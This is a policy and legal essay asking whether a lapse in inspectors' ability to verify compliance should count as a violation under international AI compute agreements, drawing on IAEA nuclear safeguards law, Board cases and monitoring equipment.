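# Should Loss of Verifiability Count as a Violation in International AI Compute Agreements?

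## The question, and how inspectors lose the ability to verify

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits or monitors AI training runs, AI deployments or the chips used for them. Inspectors have to check that each party complies, and sooner or later there will be a site they cannot check. Suppose a country has accepted a limit on the size of training runs, and inspectors monitor a data centre there with 10,000 high-end AI chips. For nine days they receive no power readings, network records or reports from the chips. When the data resume, the operator says that a fault took down the monitoring equipment and that the site did only ordinary customer work in the meantime. The inspectors have no evidence that confirms or contradicts this.

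Nine days is long enough to matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up a computation). An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, performs about $10^{15}$ of these a second at the precision usual for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. Over nine days, or 777,600 seconds, the dark site could have performed

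$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 777{,}600 \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is three times the limit. It would have crossed the line within three days. A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that the same draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would manage about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in the same nine days, half the level at which the draft begins to require approval and monitoring. So the length of a gap means little until one knows how many chips stood behind it.

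The agreement needs a rule for such days, and both of the obvious rules are bad. If a gap carries no penalty, a government that wants to cheat can arrange a fault, train the model, and then restore the feed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that one can get around nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. An unpenalized gap supplies such compute on demand inside a declared building, so the government doesn't have to hide any chips.

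If every gap in monitoring counted as a violation instead, states that kept the rules would be falsely accused and treated as violators. Cameras and networks fail in honest countries too, and a state with several hundred monitored sites would probably have faults every year. A government that expected false accusations would have less reason to join, and one that had already joined would have less reason to comply, since compliance would no longer protect it.

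Better equipment narrows the problem but does not remove it, and how much doubt to accept remains a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides haggled over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven, but neither number came from technical experts. The talks on a comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. Daley also sketches a US–Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs, in which the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. That seems right, because once inspectors can no longer verify compliance, everyone who argues about the rule already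 knows whom it will hurt.

### What a compute agreement would monitor

No binding international compute agreement exists as of December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits computing. The UN Secretary-General has called for a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but no framework has been agreed. So far there are only proposals, which have much in common.

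They begin with the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, and few companies can make them, so inspectors can hope to follow each one from the factory to a known building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them. Inspectors can count chips in person. Chips could also confirm roughly where they are by exchanging signals with several distant servers and timing the delay, an option that MIRI's *Summary* describes, with the warning that present chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key and faking the location. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is also the home of Scher and colleagues' draft.)

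Training runs are harder to verify, because most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one. Inspectors might have data centres keep logs, repeat a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and compare the declared workload with power draw and network traffic. Chips could send attestations, cryptographically signed reports about their identity, state or workload. Seven of the eight proposals would also put inspectors on site, and five would install tamper-proof cameras.

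For deployed models, inspectors need to establish whether the system now serving users is the one that passed the agreed tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats this as part of the same problem, which is to identify the models, data and code that ran on the chips and then test them. It describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use external devices (network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power), and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If one layer fails, inspectors can still verify compliance through another that works. But many of the technical components do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker.

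All this concerns sites that inspectors know about. A secret, undeclared data centre is a different problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first to become unmanageable as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A rule about lost verifiability does nothing against a secret site, because it covers only sites that inspectors could once verify.

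### The nuclear model

Most of the experience with such losses comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency, under which the state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify that the declaration is correct and complete. The Agency's staff inspect and report. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state is in non-compliance, the formal finding that it has breached its safeguards agreement. The Board can suspend technical assistance, but its main instrument is a report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and where five of the fifteen members hold a veto. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to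 Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the Agency's safeguards department, points out that the Agency has neither the authority nor the means to stop a diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons or for unknown purposes. The paper counts eight cases of breach that reached the Board up to 2020. In four of them, Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria, the Board found the state non-compliant and the case went to the Security Council for action.

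### Three ways to lose sight of a site

Loss of verifiability means that the inspecting body can no longer tell whether a party is keeping a rule. It can happen without anyone choosing it, or through a choice made by the party or an outsider.

A monitoring failure is a loss through accident, wear, outage or error, with no decision by the party. If a camera in a nuclear store stops recording during a power cut, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material is and what was done with it. They may then have to measure or count everything again, work that Baker and colleagues cite the IAEA as describing as time-consuming and costly. With AI, inspectors who repeat a piece of an honest operator's declared computation can get a different answer from the one on record, even when the equipment works perfectly. This can happen because computers round numbers, so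 the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and many AI chips do not fix that order.

Refusal is a loss of verifiability that a party causes by denying access or information, or by removing monitoring equipment. Iran declared a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 and has still not let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under a compute agreement, a government might similarly turn inspectors away from a data hall, saying that the hall is used for military work. That may be true, and negotiators can provide for such cases through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. A state that also refuses managed access has a much weaker excuse.

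In third-party loss, someone other than the inspected party causes inspectors to lose the ability to verify. Inspectors left Iraq in March 2003 ahead of American military action, and Iraq had not sent them away. At a data centre, hackers could disable the servers that collect the chips' attestations, or a missile could hit the building.

Real cases move from one kind of loss to another. The IAEA lost access to key Iranian sites when Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025, and *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. That is third-party loss. But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States,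 Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" at the Board's November 2026 meeting. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Both sides have a point, but about different periods. The attacks explain why the inspectors left, but as time passes they become a weaker explanation for why the inspectors have not returned, unless the danger continues, as Iran maintains it does.

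In the case of the dark data centre, the inspectors also do not know the cause. A failed power supply, a technician ordered to pull a cable and a foreign hacker would all leave them with the same blank screen. A state that has refused verification will want to call it a technical failure. Any rule that treats these cases differently therefore needs a way to find out which one occurred, and to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when nobody can tell.

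### What a loss can mean in law

An agreement can make the loss of verifiability itself a violation. Inspectors then need to prove only that the loss happened and, if the rule is sensibly drawn, that the party caused it, not that anyone trained a forbidden model. Nuclear practice treats obstruction similarly: the IAEA's glossary, which UNIDIR reproduces, lists obstructing inspectors, interfering with safeguards equipment and preventing verification among its examples of non-compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation.

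Alternatively, a loss of verifiability can create a presumption that the party carried out a forbidden training run, with the monitoring gap taking the place of proof. If the presumption is rebuttable, the party can clear itself by showing otherwise, so the operator of the dark data centre would have to produce stored logs, electricity bills or customer records for the nine days. Baker and colleagues also mention this option, and say that nuclear non-proliferation already presumes a substantive violation when a state is uncooperative. This somewhat oversimplifies the process, because, as Heinonen explains, the state first gets an opportunity to account for any inconsistency, including denied access. The weakness of a presumption is that an innocent operator has nothing to show if the fault that stopped the monitoring also destroyed the logs.

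A loss of verifiability can also permit action without a finding of guilt. Paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement lets the Board report a state to the Security Council when the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. In AI proposals, the action is usually to power down the hardware. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten adopt from Scher and colleagues, operators switch off hardware wherever verification gives no assurance, and inspectors then check that it stays off. Baker and colleagues would reserve such precautionary pauses for extreme cases, after requests for clarification, focused investigation and more intrusive checks.

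This last approach may be the mildest for a nuclear report, but for a data centre it can do as much harm as a penalty. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept shutdown for emergencies and transitions but warn that the chips may be supporting critical services or producing a great deal of economic value. A pause also guarantees only that no violation is under way in the halls that are off, and doesn't establish what happened during the nine days. If someone did train a model then, the finished file may already be stored elsewhere.

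One agreement can combine all of these. It might treat removing a camera as a violation in itself, presume that a forbidden run took place when a large site has a long gap in monitoring and no surviving logs, and allow a temporary shutdown in either case.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Safeguards texts show which of these effects states have been willing to write down, and the record of the Board shows what they did when a case came up. That record is short and heavily political, so it is better at showing how a rule can fail than how often it does. The comparison with AI is also limited because inspectors who lose sight of uranium can often weigh it again later, whereas a finished computation leaves only records and perhaps a model. Daley adds that some arms-control agreements rested partly on an acceptance of parity, which a race for a lasting lead in AI may not offer. Daley would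 therefore borrow the methods of arms control without assuming its strategic conditions.

Mathematical models of inspection can show how a penalty for gaps changes a cheater's calculation and how many honest parties it would catch, but only for the error rates assumed. Failure data from real computing equipment can supply some of those rates, but nobody has yet run a monitoring system of this kind between rival states. The draft AI agreements show how their designers would respond to a failed check, but no government has experienced the consequences of such a response.

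## What nuclear safeguards law says when inspectors cannot verify

The IAEA's Statute, its 1956 founding treaty, sets out the Agency's powers in general terms. The details come from INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement that the Agency's Board approved in 1971. The Statute provides mainly for states that have broken their undertakings, while paragraph 19 of the model agreement covers cases in which inspectors cannot tell whether a state has done so.

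### The Statute

Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", as needed to account for nuclear material and determine whether a state is complying. Read alone, it would make almost any denial of access a breach. But these rights apply only to the extent relevant to the particular arrangement, so they depend on what each agreement incorporates, as *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) notes. INFCIRC/153 grants much less access. On routine inspections, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the Agency have specified beforehand. A compute agreement could similarly grant broad access in the treaty but restrict inspectors to a short list of rooms in the annex.

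Article XII.C covers what happens after a breach. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach at once and reports it to all member states and the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not remedy it within a reasonable time, the Board can curtail assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

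The reporting process is not automatic, because the Board must first find, by a majority of the members voting, that non-compliance has occurred. The word "shall" governs every step, and Findlay (2016) remarks in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the process looks automatic on paper. There is also no deadline. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 24 September 2005 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026) but decided to report it to the Security Council only in February 2006 (Goldschmidt, *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, 2009).

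Article III.B.4 provides another route to the Security Council by requiring the Agency to notify the Council if its work raises questions within the Council's competence. The article does not mention a breach, so even under the Statute an unresolved question can reach the Council without anyone declaring the state in violation. The Board's 2005 resolution on Iran cited both articles.

### Steps before the Board decides

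Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Because the definition includes "purposes unknown", inspectors who establish that a state has diverted plutonium do not also have to find the bomb. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that without that phrase the IAEA would face a standard of proof it could hardly ever meet. The counterpart in a compute agreement would be a large block of chip time that an operator plainly used and cannot explain, and inspectors would not have to find the model it was used to train.

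However, "purposes unknown" covers diverted material. If the cameras were off and the inspectors cannot tell whether anything is missing, paragraph 28 does not help them much, and they have to start by asking for more information.

The state must make a special report without delay, and without being asked, if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than the agreed limits allow. The same applies if the containment, such as the walls and locks around the material, has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could have removed material without authorization. Under paragraph 73, the Agency may then make a special inspection to check the report. It may also make one if it considers the information from the state, including explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for its work. The Agency does not need evidence of diversion to request a special inspection.

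A special inspection still depends on the state's cooperation. Under the IAEA's model text, the agency and the state must consult at once, and inspectors get any additional access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question goes to the Board or to arbitration. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

INFCIRC/153 also provides, in paragraph 76(d), that if a state concludes that unusual circumstances require it to limit access for an extended period, the state and the Agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. The Director General reports the arrangement to the Board. Carlson gives a major safety problem as an example. A fire in a data hall would be a similar case under an AI compute agreement. As of 2022, no state had invoked the clause.

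Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that there has been no diversion, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even during a formal dispute between them. A state therefore cannot use arbitration to postpone the action. The Board used this wording with Iran in November 2022 (IAEA, 2025). Such a call is an order to help with verification, and a state can obey it without admitting anything.

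### Paragraph 19

The Board's strongest power under the agreement applies when it examines the information from the Director General and finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It may then make the reports that Article XII.C provides for, including the one to the Security Council, and take the other measures in that article where they apply.

The Board has to find only that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted. It need not find that material is missing, that the state lied, or that the state caused the loss of verifiability. Read literally, the provision could cover a flood that destroyed the seals and records of a plutonium store, even though the state had done nothing wrong.

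The drafters added two protections. First, the Board must take account of how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided. If one camera in a store has failed but the seals are intact and the last count was correct, the Board has far less reason to act than if it can no longer monitor any of the store. Second, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide any necessary reassurance. Applied to the dark data centre from the previous section, these protections would require the inspectors to consider whether other sources, such as network taps outside the building, covered part of the nine days, and would give the operator time to produce its own records.

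The text does not specify how much assurance is enough or how long a reasonable opportunity lasts. Paragraph 22 lets either side take most disputes about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both, but it expressly excludes disputes over a finding under paragraph 19 and over what the Board does as a result. Both protections therefore depend on the Board's willingness to apply them to itself. That may be tolerable when the result is a report to the United Nations. If the result were the shutdown of a data centre with 10,000 chips, the parties to a compute agreement would probably want some kind of appeal.

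### Why the drafters did not require proof

The committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 was open to every member state and needed 82 sessions to agree, according to the IAEA's account. Carlson draws on a long review that American participants in those negotiations prepared for the US government in 1984. At the time, people were asking whether inspectors would have caught any misuse of the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. The US government kept the review classified until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997).

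According to the review, the committee thought the Agency was unlikely ever to be able to prove diversion, because real cases would seldom be clear-cut. The Agency might do everything it could and still have only a suspicion. Paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board use its powers under the Statute in that situation, "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance".

The committee also worried about the opposite error. States wanted protection against action over trivial matters that were not central to the question of diversion. The opportunity to reassure the Board was part of that protection, but if a state stays silent when the Board asks for reassurance, its silence becomes a further ground for action.

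The review is good but limited evidence of what the drafters intended. Members of one delegation wrote it, though participants and experts from other countries checked the text before it was final. The committee's official records are not public, and Carlson says they seem to have been incomplete anyway. But the review fits the wording of paragraph 19, which would be hard to explain if the drafters had wanted the Board to wait for proof.

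### Whether inability is itself non-compliance

Lawyers disagree about what it means legally when the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify. Carlson treats this finding as a way of reaching non-compliance, because paragraph 19 refers to the reports in Article XII.C, which are reports of non-compliance. A Board with enough suspicion of diversion can therefore find non-compliance and report it. On this view, the word "may" in paragraph 19 only confirms that the Board has the power to report, and does not let it find a state non-compliant without reporting it.

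The evidence favours the alternative reading, that inability to verify is a separate ground for reporting. Article XII.C of the Statute uses "shall" for non-compliance, while paragraph 19, whose drafters had the Statute to refer to, uses "may" for inability. The sentence Carlson quotes from the negotiating review also supports this reading. If paragraph 19 exists for cases in which the Board cannot definitively find non-compliance, it would be strange to call those cases non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the sponsors of the Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran list non-compliance and the Director General's inability to give assurance as separate points.

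The disagreement makes little difference when a state refuses to cooperate. Carlson argues that a state that frustrates the working of the agreement by refusing commits a material breach, a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The Board can then find non-compliance without deciding whether the state diverted anything. Carlson reserves this for states that make no good-faith effort to find another way of satisfying the inspectors. The two readings lead to different results after a monitoring failure or a third-party loss, because the state has broken no promise. It could still be labelled a violator on Carlson's reading, while the other reading would allow the Board to pass the case on without that label.

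Sources also disagree about what the Agency has to be able to verify. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the blog founded by law professor Daniel Joyner, defends the narrow view that INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors check the material a state has declared, but that they need further legal authority to search for undeclared material. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the wider view that the Agency may verify both that a declaration is correct and that it is complete. The Agency also takes the wider view and, as Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) reports, cites the Board's repeated confirmations since 1992. Carlson adds that paragraph 19 covers all material "required to be safeguarded", which must include material that a state should have declared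 but did not.

The wider view seems right for a treaty meant to prevent secret bombs, since otherwise a state could escape the ban by declaring nothing. But under that view, inspectors are very often unable to verify compliance. The Agency reported that it was "unable to provide credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared material. Nor does it give that assurance for states that lack an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If the lack of assurance were enough for a report to the Security Council, the Board could report many countries that nobody suspects. A compute agreement would have the same problem if its rule on lost verifiability covered secret data centres.

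### How sure the Board has to be

Neither the Statute nor the model agreement defines non-compliance, and Findlay, an Australian scholar and former diplomat, notes that member states have not tried to agree on a definition. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) reviews safeguards terms, including "diversion" and "non-compliance", and some of the terms it covers change meaning with the type of agreement. In 2003 the Agency's legal office widened the room for judgment by advising that the Director General had discretion over whether and when to report non-compliance, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

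Carlson proposes the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, and it must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state. It may not conclude that the purpose was a weapon just because it does not know the purpose. This test is sensible for diversion but fits paragraph 19 less well. There the Board has to decide whether the Agency can verify, and it can be quite certain that the Agency cannot while thinking it unlikely that the state cheated. Carlson seems to recognize this, and for paragraph 19 refers to sufficient grounds for suspicion, a lower and vaguer standard.

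Where a state has failed to declare something, Carlson would begin with a rebuttable presumption that the omission may be part of a plan to divert material. How hard that is to rebut depends on what the state left out, since a state can plausibly say it forgot some laboratory samples but would struggle to say the same about a whole enrichment plant.

Goldschmidt, who formerly headed the Agency's safeguards department, relies less on probability and more on what the state did. The article's list of clear cases includes undeclared production of nuclear material and the obstruction and interference named in the Agency's glossary. Failures to declare count if they went on for a long time or the state concealed them. A military connection makes a case more serious, but the Board does not have to prove one. When someone has unplugged a camera, this test is much easier to apply than a test of what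 probably happened while the camera was off.

In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay (2015) doubts that any definition would settle the argument. Findlay describes the hard cases as "ambiguous, suspicious but not damning" and argues that careful drafting would only shift the dispute to the meaning of the new words. This is true of intent and military purpose, but less so of plain events, such as whether a government turned inspectors away on a given date. Much of a rule on lost verifiability could rest on such events.

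### South Korea and Egypt

In two cases the Board made no finding even though the facts of the breach were largely settled. In August 2004 South Korea told the Agency that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced only about 200 milligrams. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s and an experiment in separating plutonium. When the Agency asked about something it had found in open sources, South Korea disclosed another enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981. The government said it had not known about or authorised this work. But Findlay, citing Goldschmidt, reports that it had refused the Agency's requests to visit the laser centre in 2002 and 2003, so the case involved refusal as well as missing declarations.

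The Board passed no resolution. Its chair summed up the discussion in November 2004 by saying that the failures were of serious concern, but that the quantities were not significant, the experiments did not appear to have continued, and South Korea was cooperating.

Egypt's case began when safeguards staff noticed scientific publications describing work the Agency did not know about. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, some uranium metal and thorium, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003, it had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had been unsure of its obligations for small quantities used in research. The Director General reported "repeated failures" in February 2005, and the Board again neither passed a resolution nor informed the Security Council.

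Carlson considers both outcomes consistent with the law. He reasons that the two countries' regulators were poorly trained or insufficiently independent, and that the Board, after looking at all the facts, could be satisfied that no material had gone to weapons. Goldschmidt considers both cases clear non-compliance and attributes the leniency partly to politics, because South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons and the Board had not yet found Iran non-compliant for worse violations. Findlay adds that the American ambassador argued against reporting South Korea while Washington wanted an automatic referral for Iran.

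The dates support Goldschmidt. When the Board dropped the matter in November 2004, the Agency had not finished checking South Korea's declarations, and it did not conclude until its report for 2007 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. On Egypt, the Director General's report of February 2005 described verification as ongoing, and Goldschmidt complained four years later that the Board had received no update. So the Board was lenient with cooperative states before it had the assurance to justify leniency. Goldschmidt accepts that Egypt and South Korea differed from Iran, since there was no sign of military involvement or of a systematic policy of concealment. But a state under a compute agreement could fairly ask why it should be declared a violator over a nine-day outage when Egypt and South Korea were not declared violators for undeclared enrichment and irradiation.

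In 2009 the Agency's legal adviser addressed Iran's return to an older version of a rule on when states must hand over design information about new nuclear plants. The adviser told the Board that this was "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations under the detailed arrangements attached to its safeguards agreement, but that it was difficult to conclude that this in itself was non-compliance with the agreement. The Agency had accepted the older rule for many years as meeting the agreement's requirements. On this approach, a state can break a supporting rule without breaching the agreement itself. A compute agreement could usefully include the same distinction, for instance by treating late delivery of a log differently from removal of the device that produces it.

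### Goldschmidt's proposal for automatic responses

Goldschmidt wants the Board to stop making some of these decisions. Any report by the Director General on safeguards problems in a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless it expressly stated otherwise. The Security Council would also pass a general resolution in advance, binding on all states. If the Board later found a state non-compliant and the state did not fully cooperate, the state would have to temporarily suspend enrichment, reprocessing and other sensitive work. A second resolution would treat withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after such a finding as a threat to international peace, and would require the withdrawing state to surrender the materials and equipment it had received under safeguards.

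Like the agreement Daley sketches, this would settle the consequences in advance. Goldschmidt also argues that a finding of non-compliance need not hurt a state that cooperates. After Libya gave up its secret weapons programme, the Board found it non-compliant in 2004 and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation. Goldschmidt thinks the Board should have treated South Korea and Egypt the same way. The Iranian case is less reassuring. As Alvira notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, the Board's finding of June 2025 came shortly before Israeli and American air strikes. The timing does not prove that the finding caused the strikes, but few governments would now regard such a finding as a formality. The Board can only ask the Security Council for restraint because, as Findlay points out, the Council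 decides for itself what to do with the information.

Goldschmidt considers at length the objection that inspectors might avoid setting off an automatic trigger. If a special report on a state counted as an accusation, the Agency's staff might put serious problems in the less detailed annual report instead. Goldschmidt thinks this risk is very low, because the Agency would be ruined if a problem it had played down turned out to be a weapons programme.

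Experience suggests that officials who dislike an automatic consequence can usually avoid it by using their discretion at an earlier step. In 2003 the United States pressed the staff to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran because it expected the word to trigger a referral to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany, which were negotiating with Iran, opposed using it. The Director General took legal advice and wrote of "breaches" instead, and as of early 2016 the staff had not used "non-compliance" in any later case. Under Goldschmidt's rule the choice of word would no longer matter, but the phrase "unless explicitly stated otherwise" would still give officials a way to avoid the consequence.

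Findlay objects to automatic findings more generally, on the grounds that none of the Agency's cases has followed the path laid down in the Statute and that the Agency needs room for unforeseen diplomatic and technical solutions. This argument is persuasive for penalties, but less so for the first response to lost access, where delay mostly helps a state with something to hide. Goldschmidt's suggestion for Syria in 2008 dealt only with that first response. It called for a resolution demanding immediate access, followed by a special inspection if Syria had not complied within 30 days. Such a deadline does not prejudge the outcome, and diplomats remain free to decide what the eventual answer means.

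All of this still needs votes. The general resolutions would have to pass the Security Council without a veto. The Board prefers consensus, and Findlay describes it as prone to ask for more verification and more reports unless the evidence is overwhelming. Over the years, support in its votes on non-compliance has declined and more members have abstained. Paragraph 19 permits the Board to report a state, but whether it does so depends on its member governments, which also have to weigh their alliances and what they expect the Security Council to do with the case.

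## Broken seals, failed cameras and war damage that were not called violations

Most losses of verifiability never become a case for the Board. Inspectors deal with them in the field, usually by attaching a new seal and recording the loss in a report. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities through remote data links. It also carried out 3,136 field verifications, with a safeguards staff of 848. The number of field verifications is fairly steady from year to year. It was 2,975 in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, and the IAEA reports more than 3,000 for 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

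The summary for 2023 includes no failure rates, but even very reliable equipment would produce regular incidents. If, for illustration, one seal in a thousand broke by accident each year and one camera in a hundred stopped, inspectors would find 26 broken seals and about 14 failed cameras. A rule that treated every lost record as a violation would then have sent the Board about 40 cases in one year, compared with the eight cases of breach that UNIDIR counted as having reached it in its whole history up to 2020.

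### How seals and cameras keep track of material

A seal shows whether someone has got into a container, but it does not keep anyone out. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes a seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container.

The simplest seal is a loop of metal wire that runs through the lid and body of the container, with its ends shut inside a small case. Each case has a unique number and pattern of markings. An inspector removes the seal, and staff at headquarters in Vienna compare it with the record they made before sending it out. Other seals use a fibre-optic cable instead of wire, and inspectors can check some on the spot with an electronic reader. Electronic seals have a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors the fibre-optic loop, logs every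 opening and closing, and protects the log with cryptography.

The type of seal affects how much inspectors can learn from a break. If they discover in June that a metal seal has been cut, they know only that someone cut it after their last visit, which might have been in March. An electronic seal might show that the loop was open for eleven minutes on 3 May, which could be too short a time to remove a hundred-tonne cask.

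Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could reach the contents through a hole in the container without breaking the seal.

Cameras record whether anyone moved an item or worked near it, and staff use software to review the images. Many devices also transmit data on their own condition, so technicians can learn of a fault in time to repair it. The data must also be authentic, so if someone has compromised a camera's security components, the Agency cannot draw conclusions from the images, even if they look normal.

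The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, such as a seal on the lid and a camera in the hall, for material that is very hard to measure again, like spent fuel inside a welded canister. This gives inspectors more confidence in the record and reduces the need for re-verification. The Agency approved a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil in the year to June 2025, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

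If each device has a 1 per cent chance of failing between two visits, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. But this holds only if no single event can disable both. A power cut can stop a camera but has no effect on a metal seal, so the two work well together. Two cameras on the same circuit give little extra protection against a power cut. In a data centre, the network taps and the server that collects the chips' attestations might share a power supply, and one fault could then stop both.

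### What happens after a seal breaks

Suppose an inspector on a routine visit finds a cut seal wire on a cask of spent fuel. The operator should already have reported it. Unless the state and the IAEA have agreed otherwise, the IAEA must be told "by the fastest means available" about any seal or camera that has been compromised or may have to be. The IAEA's examples include seals broken by accident or in an emergency. If the operator didn't report the cut wire, both the cut and the failure to report it need an explanation.

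At this point the Agency has a "safeguards implementation issue", which means only that something needs clarification or follow-up. The inspector examines the cask and asks the operator what happened. The operator might say that a forklift caught the wire. The inspector compares this account with the maintenance log, the state's accounting reports and the camera images. If the log shows no work that day but the images show a crane above the cask, the Agency has a "discrepancy", an inconsistency within the records or between the records and what inspectors or their devices observed. If nobody can explain it, the Agency may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing.

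According to the glossary, a warning from a seal or camera "does not necessarily indicate that material has been removed", and verifying the material ultimately resolves the question. This is usually the surest method, but if inspectors can't do it at once, they can add another seal to preserve the contents until someone measures them. For spent fuel in a storage pool, they can look for the blue glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. They also have a gamma-ray scanner that can detect the loss of a single fuel pin.

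Powders and liquids are harder, because inspectors have to weigh and sample them, and every measurement has some error. For each accounting period they compare what should be there with what they find:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{closing stock}.$$

MUF (material unaccounted for) is seldom exactly zero. If the error in the calculation were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 kilograms, a plutonium plant that had lost nothing would still show a shortfall of 8 kilograms or more about 5 per cent of the time. The Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A state could also hide a real diversion within this margin. So re-verification is strong evidence for items that inspectors can count, but weaker evidence for material that passes through a large plant in bulk.

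If the cask's contents match the records, the inspectors attach a new seal and close the case. Usually within 60 days of the inspection, the Agency tells the state which discrepancies it found and whether it has resolved them.

If the contents do not match, or the operator will not let inspectors check them, the Agency may classify the case as an "anomaly". The term covers unusual conditions that might result from diversion and anything else that prevents or restricts the Agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. The glossary's examples include evidence of tampering, denial of access and failure to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so an anomaly need not be anyone's fault.

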